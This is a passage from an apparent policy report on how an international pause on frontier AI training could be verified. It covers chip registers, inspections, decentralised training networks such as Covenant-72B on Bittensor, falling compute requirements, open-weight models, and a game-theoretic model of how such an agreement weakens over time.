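Interviews could expose people who don't intend to reveal anything, if their accounts conflict. Baker and colleagues propose restricting the questions to an agreed list to protect commercial and military secrets. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology, so inspectors could start them quickly, but nobody knows how reliable they would be against a small, loyal group.

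Intelligence agencies can work without the suspect state's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspectors. Under an AI agreement, states with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that agencies first identify individuals and organisations likely to do banned research, then watch financial records for suspicious hiring or chip rentals. They could also run sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project or owners willing to rent chips to one. This is one of the few approaches that could find a previously unknown developer, since even an anonymous developer has to get staff and hardware from somewhere. It would also put many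 innocent researchers under surveillance.

Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three independent methods each have a 20% chance of finding a site, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them finds it. Hiding a large site from satellites can also require extra staff and contractors, any of whom might reveal it. But a project careful enough to escape one method is probably better than average at escaping the others, so the true chance would be lower than 49%.

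### What inspectors could do now

The table below sets out what each kind of evidence could reveal and whether inspectors could use it today.

| Source of evidence | Who owns the chips and where they are | What the chips are doing | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and factory records | Buyers and, with tracking, destinations | Nothing | Usable now, with gaps for older chips |
| Inspections and cameras | Whether declared chips are present and stay there | Little, unless inspectors also see code or records | Usable now if the host grants access |
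| Satellite images and electricity records | Location of large sites | Roughly whether a site is operating | Usable now for large sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possibly hidden sites and their owners | Possibly the purpose of a project | Usable now; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Possibly hidden sites and their owners | Possibly the purpose of a project | Usable now; hard for others to check |
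| Sensors and data interception | Nothing about hidden chips | Whether activity matches the owner's account | Needs research and manufacturing |
| Rerunning declared work | Nothing about hidden chips | Whether the owner described the work truthfully | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Security features in chips | Possibly a chip's approximate location | Possibly a record of its work | Needs much stronger security |

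Researchers disagree about how soon governments could verify an agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research first. They still thought verification would probably be feasible if governments needed it very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than rely on detecting secret data centres, partly because they expect these to be hard to find.

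Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are less optimistic about the present. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. Their view differs partly because of what they assume governments will tolerate. They deliberately assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that an agreement may have to cover that work. States could start verifying much sooner if they let foreign inspectors watch everything.

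### When inspection exposes secrets

States have good reasons to refuse that much access. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure a rival, but not so much that the rival can exploit what it learns. If no form of inspection meets both conditions, states may keep arming even though an agreement would benefit them all.

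The conflict between transparency and security could be severe in AI. An inspector who saw enough to confirm that a training run was legal might also see the developer's code and data. If the inspector could copy the weights, a rival would get the finished model without paying to train it. Harack and colleagues call this conflict the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

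Revealing where chips are is less dangerous than revealing what they do. A location could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A declaration of ownership contains no code or weights, so the risk of exposing secrets is a weaker objection to a register than to checks on how people use the chips.

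For those checks, researchers have proposed methods that give inspectors an answer without showing them the underlying data. In one version, a data centre keeps a log of every job its chips run. Inspectors pick some of the jobs and rerun them in a separate data centre that both sides have examined and trust. The equipment there compares the results with the log and releases very little information, perhaps only whether the two match. Inspectors then check that the declared jobs account for all the time the chips were working, using measurements such as power consumption.

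Small errors in that accounting matter a lot at a low threshold. A cluster of 10,000 H100s provides 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of those hours, the remaining 5% is enough for 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP at the speeds used above, almost four times the MIRI draft's limit. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the same gap would hardly matter. More precise measurement could shrink the gap, but Baker and colleagues think this might take one monitoring device per chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

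MIRI describes a less intrusive check in which the owner would give inspectors temporary access to samples of ordinary work, to learn its usual pattern of power use and network traffic. Inspectors could then watch for unusual patterns from outside, without seeing any code. MIRI warns that such indirect methods are hard to make reliable against a state trying to deceive inspectors.

A different approach, called confidential computing, uses protected hardware to run a test that both sides have approved. The inspector sees the result but not the model, and the developer can't see or alter the test while it runs. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a hostile state, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading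 companies' chips.

All these methods apply to declared chips. To find out whether a suspicious building contains undeclared chips, inspectors have to go inside. If the building is a weapons laboratory with no AI chips, they may learn secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces this problem by letting the host of a challenge inspection cover sensitive equipment and remove papers. Inspectors looking for AI chips could accept similar limits, because seeing whether a building contains a large cluster takes much less access than working out what the cluster is computing.

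A government that refuses entry may be hiding a cluster or protecting something else. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as presumptive evidence of a violation, as states do in nuclear non-proliferation. That would put pressure on a cheating government, but it would also let a hostile state demand access to any secret site by claiming to suspect that it holds AI chips. To prevent this, the parties could require evidence before each inspection. The accuser might then have to reveal an informant or a surveillance method, and might prefer to leave the site uninspected.

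## Training spread over many sites or many volunteers

Searches for hidden data centres target buildings that could each hold a whole training run, but developers can also divide a run among several data centres or among machines that people contribute over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* defines distributed training as having one organisation in charge and decentralised training, in its purest form, as having nobody in charge. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, which makes a large company with several data centres seem as hard to find as a crowd of volunteers.

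### One owner with several sites

Companies spread training over several sites mainly to get enough electricity. The largest runs of mid-2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts, which is hard to obtain in one place. OpenAI and Google have both trained leading models across several data centres. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, said Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to link its sites.

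Spreading training over many sites does not hide who owns them. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across multiple locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up. Linking many small sites would also require a lot of new fibre, and people would notice the construction.

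Inspectors would have to count a company's sites together instead of judging each one alone. The MIRI draft already provides for this by counting chips that work together on a task as one cluster.

### How training can tolerate slow connections

Volunteers have to train over slow internet connections, a problem large companies can avoid by laying cable. In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works through a different part of the data. After every batch, which may take a few seconds, the groups share and average their changes to keep the copies identical.

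This is far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one round of averaging would take about eight days. The model needed about 235,000 rounds, so training it would take about 5,000 years.

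Low-communication training makes these rounds much rarer. The best-known method, DiLoCo, came from researchers at Google DeepMind in 2023. Each node, meaning a self-contained group of chips, starts from the same weights θ and trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. Node r ends up with slightly different weights, θ_r, and sends out the difference. In a simple version with R nodes, the new shared model is

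θ_new = θ − α × (1/R) × Σ(θ − θ_r)

where α sets how far the shared model moves. If α is 1, the result is just the average of all the copies. Every node then starts again from θ_new.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* gives an example of how much time nodes save by exchanging data less often. If a batch takes 4 seconds and an exchange over the internet takes 60, nodes that exchange after every batch spend only 6% of their time training. If they exchange after every 500 batches, they spend 97% of their time training.

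Developers can also make each message smaller. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which each node sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. It used 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 to say where it belonged, whereas sending everything would have taken 32 bits per change. The message therefore shrank by a factor of

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

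Each node recorded what it left out of a message and added most of it to the next one, so small changes were mostly delayed rather than lost. The nodes also exchanged messages only once every 30 steps. Together, leaving out data and sending fewer messages cut traffic about 4,400-fold.

Distributed training wastes some computation, because copies of the model that train separately diverge, and averaging them loses part of what each has learned. Epoch AI, citing a 2025 study led by Zachary Charles, reports that going from one node to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

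That extrapolation may be too pessimistic. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* draws on the same study and stresses that low-communication methods did better as models grew, and in some settings beat ordinary training. Either way, the penalty is small compared with the gap in computing power between volunteers and the leading companies.

Reinforcement learning is even better suited to scattered machines. In this stage of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, and each node can do this alone and send the results back as text. An article in Transformer warned that if this stage came to dominate training, developers might no longer need the large facilities and fibre links that governments can easily see.

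The results so far are mixed. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites an independent comparison in which INTELLECT-2, the model Prime Intellect trained over a volunteer network, seems to have done worse than the existing model it started from. The cause may be how developers were using reinforcement learning generally, rather than the volunteer network.

### How far behind the volunteers are

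In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models of the day, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up around 2031.

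Epoch doubts that they will continue, because it thinks volunteer networks are unlikely to gather enough chips. Ege Erdil, one of its researchers, had earlier told the publication Transformer that the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training. By December, however, Epoch thought developers had enough untried ways to save bandwidth to make much larger runs technically feasible.

Idle chips are plentiful in principle, since even the largest data centre held less than 2% of the world's AI computing power. Nobody knows how much of the remaining power its owners would lend to a volunteer network, so Epoch AI looked at two networks that had persuaded strangers to contribute hardware.

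Folding@home uses spare capacity on volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. A network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly what it took to train the leading models of 2023 and early 2024. This comparison somewhat overstates what a volunteer network could train, because protein simulation divides into independent pieces far more easily than training does.

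The other comparison is Bitcoin, a network that outlasted China's ban on mining. Its miners own about $30 billion of equipment. Most of those machines can only mine, so the comparison is about how much money such a network can attract. The same sum would buy a one-gigawatt AI data centre, enough to train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would still have been a frontier model in 2025. Bitcoin attracted that investment by paying its miners, so a training network would presumably have to pay its contributors too.

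Epoch AI estimates from these cases that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of between 50 and 5,000, enough for three to six more years of growth at the current pace. At the current 20-fold a year, however, growth by a factor of 50 would take only 16 months, and growth by a factor of 5,000 just under three years. Frontier runs would have grown almost 100-fold in those three years, so even in the best case decentralised runs would still be about 20 times smaller. This strengthens Epoch's conclusion that they will not catch up this decade.

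A pause would change that conclusion, because the leading companies would have stopped while the volunteers kept growing. At 20-fold growth a year, volunteers would close a 1,000-fold gap in a little over two years, and Epoch considers 1,000-fold growth possible. Many draft agreements also set their limits well below the frontier. Volunteer networks therefore matter more under an agreement that restrains the large companies than in an unrestricted race.

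### Covenant-72B and its successors

The largest test so far is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. The start-up Covenant AI organised its training on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays people for contributing to AI projects. The project launched on 12 September 2025, according to Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, a post by the project's own team. The team published the finished model in March 2026.

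Earlier projects on this scale admitted only approved contributors, but anyone with suitable hardware could join this one. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 accounts over the run. At most 20 contributed to any one round, and the average was 16.9. For every 20 minutes of training, the nodes spent 70 seconds exchanging results.

The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier decentralised models and with Llama 2, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. The compute figures assume six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data, which is a common rule of thumb. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

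| Model | Weights | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU score | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% | Anyone with the hardware |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% | Meta only |

Covenant-72B matched a good model from 2023 with less compute, though it benefited from newer data and training methods. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use it in 2023 or 2024, but that it looked a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

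While the run was under way, Epoch AI estimated the network's speed at 9 × 10^17 operations a second, about 300 times slower than the largest data centres. The published results suggest the speed was lower. The run averaged 16.9 nodes and needed about 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes each, or 80 days. That works out at around 7 × 10^16 operations a second, more than 4,000 times slower than the largest data centres.

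The run was large, however, by the standards of some of the draft agreements. It used 48 times the compute above which the MIRI draft requires advance permission, and almost half the amount at which that draft bans training. American and Chinese inspectors would have had to attend every site, even though the project itself did not need to know where the sites were.

The contributors were hardly hobbyists, since each node needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. These are a little more than twice as fast as H100s, so a node would count as about 18 H100-equivalents and its owner would have to register it under the MIRI draft. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz estimates that such a node costs about $50 an hour and complains that almost no one can afford to join. Cruz works on a competing project, but the hardware requirement comes from Covenant's own paper.

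His project divides the model among the machines, so each machine needs only one chip and holds only part of the model. In mid-2026 it began training a model with 100 billion weights, which he calls the largest run of its kind. The run stopped after about two days because of cost, having used about 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B. It ran on 48 chips in five American data centres, and outsiders could not yet join.

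On the earlier trend, somebody should have completed a training run several times larger than Covenant-72B by late 2026, but nobody appears to have published one. The runs completed since March do not support the claim in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) that decentralised training is a third competitor gaining on the United States and China.

### Who is known in a volunteer network

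Many of the people behind Covenant-72B are easy to name, even though it sounds like the work of an anonymous crowd. Nine researchers signed the paper, including two from Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Sam Dare, who founded the company Covenant AI, and Jacob Steeves, who co-founded Bittensor, are both publicly known. Three people hold the keys used to approve upgrades to Bittensor's network.

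The run also relied on Cloudflare, an American internet firm. Contributors uploaded their results to storage accounts there, and the other nodes downloaded them. Software called a validator scored each contribution by how much it improved the model, then chose which to include. Because of such arrangements, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* could say in 2025 that no training network was yet fully decentralised. A network still has a centre if its nodes combine their work through one server, or if one organisation assigns tasks and monitors the machines.

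The contributors are the least known, because the blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, identifies them only by account. Accounts can change hands, so even the count of 70 is a minimum. Templar Research points out that the system keeps transparent, time-stamped records of contributions, so an investigator could see what each account did without knowing who owned it.

Cryptocurrency cases give some idea of whom a court could reach. In 2023 a federal court in California fined Ooki DAO, a trading platform that its token holders governed by vote, and ordered its website shut. The court treated the group as an unincorporated association, and nobody showed up to defend it. In 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. He was a developer of Tornado Cash, which hides the origin of cryptocurrency. Its core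 kept running because its developers had given up the power to change it.

If courts treated AI training networks in the same way, the people and firms around Covenant-72B would fall out roughly as follows.

| Role | Who filled it | What they could promise | Whom a court could probably reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol authors | Steeves and the others who approve upgrades | To change the network's rules or payments, if they really control them | The authors, but not every copy of their code |
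| Coordinator | Covenant AI | To stop organising runs | The company and its staff |
| Funders | Steeves and other investors | To stop investing | Most of them |
| Service providers | Cloudflare, and any firm that rented out chips | To refuse service | The firms, and through them their customer records |
| Contributors | At least 70 accounts | Nothing as a group | Those whom investigators can identify |
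| Token holders | Anyone who bought the currency | Nothing as a group | Those who hold tokens through a regulated exchange or fund |

An agreement could therefore put pressure on most of such a network through people who can be identified and located, but none of those people can guarantee that the training will stop. An unplanned test of this came in April 2026, when Bittensor's best-known coordinator quit.

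On 9 April, Dare announced that Covenant AI was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), he called the promise that no single entity controlled the network "a lie" and said that Steeves in effect controlled the three-person group that approves upgrades. He also accused Steeves of cutting off payments to Covenant's projects. The price of TAO, Bittensor's currency, fell 15% within two hours.

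Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments and no more privileges than any other token holder. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) notes that he did not answer the claim about the upgrade group. He confirmed that he had invested in Dare's teams and said his recent sales of their tokens amounted to less than 1% of that investment.

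The dispute matters for an agreement because it concerns whom a government would have to influence. If Dare is right, a government could change how the whole network operates by persuading or compelling one person. If Steeves is right, it would have to deal with many token holders and operators.

Training resumed within days, though accounts differ on who restarted it. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) credits contributors who restarted Covenant's projects from published code, with no central operator. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* says Steeves rebuilt the training project and launched its first model on 13 April, four days after Dare's announcement. BlockEden.xyz sells services to cryptocurrency developers and TAO Daily is a Bittensor community site, so neither source is neutral. But on both accounts, a promise by Covenant AI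 to stop would not have kept the network idle for a week.

Losing the coordinator seems to have reduced what the network could do. Steeves promised a model with a trillion weights, and BlockEden.xyz reported a plan to train it in May, but no such model seems to have appeared. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the model that did appear, which has 10 billion weights and came out of a 70-day contest ending in August. Contributors took turns trying to improve on the current best version, and 203 of their 2,163 attempts succeeded.

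The published method remained available after the people who had used it best left, but the skill and organisation needed for a large run did not transfer as easily. An agreement that bound the capable coordinators might therefore keep volunteer networks well below the frontier without stopping them. However, one episode in one network is weak evidence for this, and a new team could acquire the same skill.

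A fully decentralised network would remove even this form of pressure. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes designs in which the nodes assign tasks, check one another's work and replace failed machines without a company coordinating them. People could run finished models in the same way, leaving no obvious person to ask for a shutdown. Developers in the field have acknowledged this problem, which they call the lack of an off switch, but have not found a clear solution. Many of their supporters see the absence of central control as the purpose of the project, because it keeps a few companies from controlling AI. They are therefore unlikely to volunteer for an agreement that depends on restoring central control.

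### Two sceptics and the replies to them

In *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), the American policy analyst Dean Ball argued that training spread over many sites would undermine rules based on compute. He mainly criticised a proposal to make American data centres check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power for a large training run. A rule that applies to each facility separately can miss a run that spans several.

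Ball also thought the whole field had reasons to improve such methods. Large companies wanted to pool their sites, universities and start-ups wanted to share scarce chips, and Chinese developers wanted to get round American export controls. He expected attempts at control to resemble the war on drugs, driving much of AI development "into the dark" and leaving governments with less control than before.

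He used "decentralized training" to mean training across several data centres, and he thought AI training was unlikely ever to resemble Folding@home, which runs on volunteers' computers. He also did not expect the leading companies to hide their training runs.

His objection is strong against rules that apply to each facility or customer separately. It is weaker against a register that tracks chips from the factory, because splitting a training run across more sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* makes this point in reply to claims that compute no longer matters, and adds that large companies should keep their lead because they can quickly adopt any method that helps volunteers. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers might arrange their hardware to escape registration and monitoring,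 and recommends countermeasures including whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and cluster thresholds based on memory as well as compute.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, raises a more basic objection in *It's just distributed computing*, arguing that "artificial intelligence" is a label for many different applications of machine learning, all running on a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. He traces primitive forms of the technology to the 1950s and says that large-scale machine learning has accompanied the internet since its rise, provoking the same worries that the public now attaches to AI. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he goes further and rejects "AI" as a useful name for something to govern.

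If he is right, negotiators trying to pause "AI" would be trying to halt a general function of computing, and the identifiable actors would include almost everyone who owns a computer. This is a fair criticism of any agreement that leaves its subject vague. It also applies to the MIRI draft's ban on research, which requires separating forbidden work on algorithms from the ordinary computer science around it.

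But the drafts mostly avoid the problem by regulating something much narrower, such as training runs above 10^24 FLOP. These runs can be measured, and the chips that make them practical come from a handful of factories, even if the software and data are everywhere. Whether this narrow definition is enough depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. Epoch AI similarly concludes from its own figures that rules relying on large data centres will not work for models below a certain size, because those models can be trained in a decentralised way. Covenant-72B suggests that in 2026 this threshold was already close to the strictest proposed limit, though still about 2,000 times below the loosest.

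## How cheaper training and released models add to the number of actors

More people become able to train a given model over time, even if their budgets don't grow, because better algorithms and data reduce the compute a capability needs and better chips reduce the cost of that compute. Developers who publish finished models also let others skip most of the training. If an agreement starts with two governments and a dozen companies, there could be many more capable actors a few years later, including some that nobody has heard of.

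### How fast the compute requirement falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most widely used estimate. Using more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, it found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold fall each year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a yearly fall of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out improvements in how developers refine models afterwards.

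More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives their result as about sixfold a year.

The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after a developer first reaches it. For each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark, MIRI's researcher found the models that set a new low for the compute used to reach that score and drew a trend line through them. The compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average of all the lines.

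In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader thought the method was unreliable because individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and suspected that two inefficient models were driving the result. The reader withdrew the second objection after seeing that, without those models, the average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold. The reader's own forecast for the following year was a fall of about 13-fold, not far from the paper's result. MIRI expected 20-fold overall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

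Some still larger figures measure the price of using a model rather than the cost of training one. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the price for a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. That fall includes the effects of cheaper hardware and changes in pricing. It also reflects developers spending more on training so that the finished model costs less to run, which doesn't make it easier for a newcomer to train a model with the same ability.

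The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for such a model's abilities falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln r

The table applies this to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. Training it in 90 days would take about 13,000 H100s at the speeds assumed earlier. If it needed only 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, it would take about 130. The last column shows when the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unregistered could train it in 90 days.

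| Fall in compute each year | Basis | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| 6-fold | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Costs fall slightly faster than this, because hardware improves too. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold annual algorithmic progress, that would cut the cost of the capability 100-fold in 3.4 years instead of 4.2.

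### Why a pause might slow the fall

These rates come from a period of unrestricted development, and there are good reasons to expect slower progress under a pause. One is that followers rely partly on distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a leader's larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute.

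Rates of cost decline that depend on distilling existing models are a poor guide to how fast the banned capabilities would become cheap, because there would be no models with those capabilities to distil. They are a much better guide for capabilities that companies had already reached when the pause began. Those would probably keep getting cheaper, because developers could still learn from the existing models.

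Algorithmic progress may also depend on growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that algorithmic gains were much smaller in small training runs. At 10^16 FLOP the total gain might be only 20-fold. Epoch AI notes that extending these results to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of this came from the switch to the transformer, which uses large amounts of compute better than earlier designs did. A ceiling on training compute would keep developers from realising part of such gains.

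That evidence is limited because the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also observes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily. And if progress depends on rare changes of design, it will come in bursts. The parties could see little progress for several years, and then one discovery could make their threshold far too high.

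Newcomers do not benefit from every improvement either. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. The paper concludes that AI technology may spread more slowly than people often assume, because part of the efficiency comes from methods that companies keep to themselves.

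### Models that anyone can download

A person who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of its developer's know-how without having to learn it. While one known developer controls the model, a government can order that developer not to release it, but once the model is published, thousands of people may have copies, and neither the developer nor the government can list who they are.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) shows that those copies need little hardware. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster too small for an agreement to monitor.

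He also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if people could modify it to cause such harm, or if it could substantially help them build a successor that would. On this definition, a company could defeat a pause by releasing a model well short of superintelligence. A group that downloaded a model able to do AI research could also recruit fewer people, so investigators would have less to notice.

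In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated, using its combined index of benchmark scores, that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by about three months on average. Informal estimates in September 2026 were six to eight months. The benchmark-based estimate may understate the lag, since developers can train for the tests. Still, on any of these estimates, models with much of the capability that the leading companies have when a pause begins would be free to download within a year, unless the agreement also stopped developers from publishing them.

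A ban on publication would be fairly easy to enforce against the companies that now release leading models, because they are known and have a great deal to lose. Secret copies would be harder to prevent, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and saves intermediate versions. Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. A company could keep a forbidden model and claim it had erased every copy, and inspectors would have no reliable way to check.

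### An agreement that weakens with time

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), economist Li Gan models a pause agreement that can fail even though every actor is known. The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

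If the leader halts and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed a, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where G is the gap when the leader halts and δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month. A follower that gets about 80% of its initial progress from diffusion needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more compute and catches up faster, which leaves the leader less time to find out and respond.

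Each country pays for monitoring. Gan measures its intensity, m, as the average number of times a month that it would uncover a secret programme. The chance of catching a cheat within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). In his example, mutual compliance is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the cheat, and a race is worth 1.0. A cheat caught in time ends up in the race. If p is the chance of being caught in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

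2.5 ≥ 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p)

which means that p must be at least 32%. That figure doesn't change during the pause, but inspectors have less and less time in which to achieve it, so monitoring has to intensify. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. That limits m to about 0.056, at which the shortest workable window is 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of cooperating, after monitoring costs |
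|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth, and both countries would rather race. Different assumptions move this date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
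|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never |

In the case with cheaper monitoring, cooperation ends at month 31.8 because the pause is nearly over, not because of cost. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and the remaining 4.2 months are no more than the follower needs to catch up. The leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed, so the model no longer applies.

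These dates aren't forecasts. Gan says the values he gives to survival and control aren't based on evidence, and he chose the monitoring cost as an illustration. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. When he replaces his assumed risks with the scenario's, which make a race far more dangerous, cooperation can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible.

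He also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. In his simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first, so a temporary lead would have to be valuable in itself, perhaps for military use. He does make one generous assumption, that every finding is true and both countries accept it.

With different numbers, the response window would still shrink as long as compute kept growing and the models stayed frozen, even between two governments that know exactly whom they are dealing with. It would shrink faster if algorithms also improved.

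### Lower thresholds and fewer chips

As training takes less compute, the parties could keep lowering the compute threshold. Suppose they start at 10^24 FLOP and want to keep banning the same capability. After three years, they would need a threshold of 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP if the compute required for that capability fell threefold a year, or 4.6 × 10^21 if it fell sixfold. If it fell 16-fold a year, they would need a threshold of 2.4 × 10^20, which a single H100 could reach in three days.

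The limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall too, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks regulating compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Lowering the threshold gains time, but how much depends on a rate of progress that nobody has measured well.

In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because research capacity grows. Capping chip production would limit that growth, and the window would stop shrinking if the stock of chips stopped growing. A cap would also slow the spread of cheap hardware to new actors. PauseAI (2024) would go further and consider limiting advances in chip design and manufacturing, in case people could one day train superintelligence on consumer hardware.

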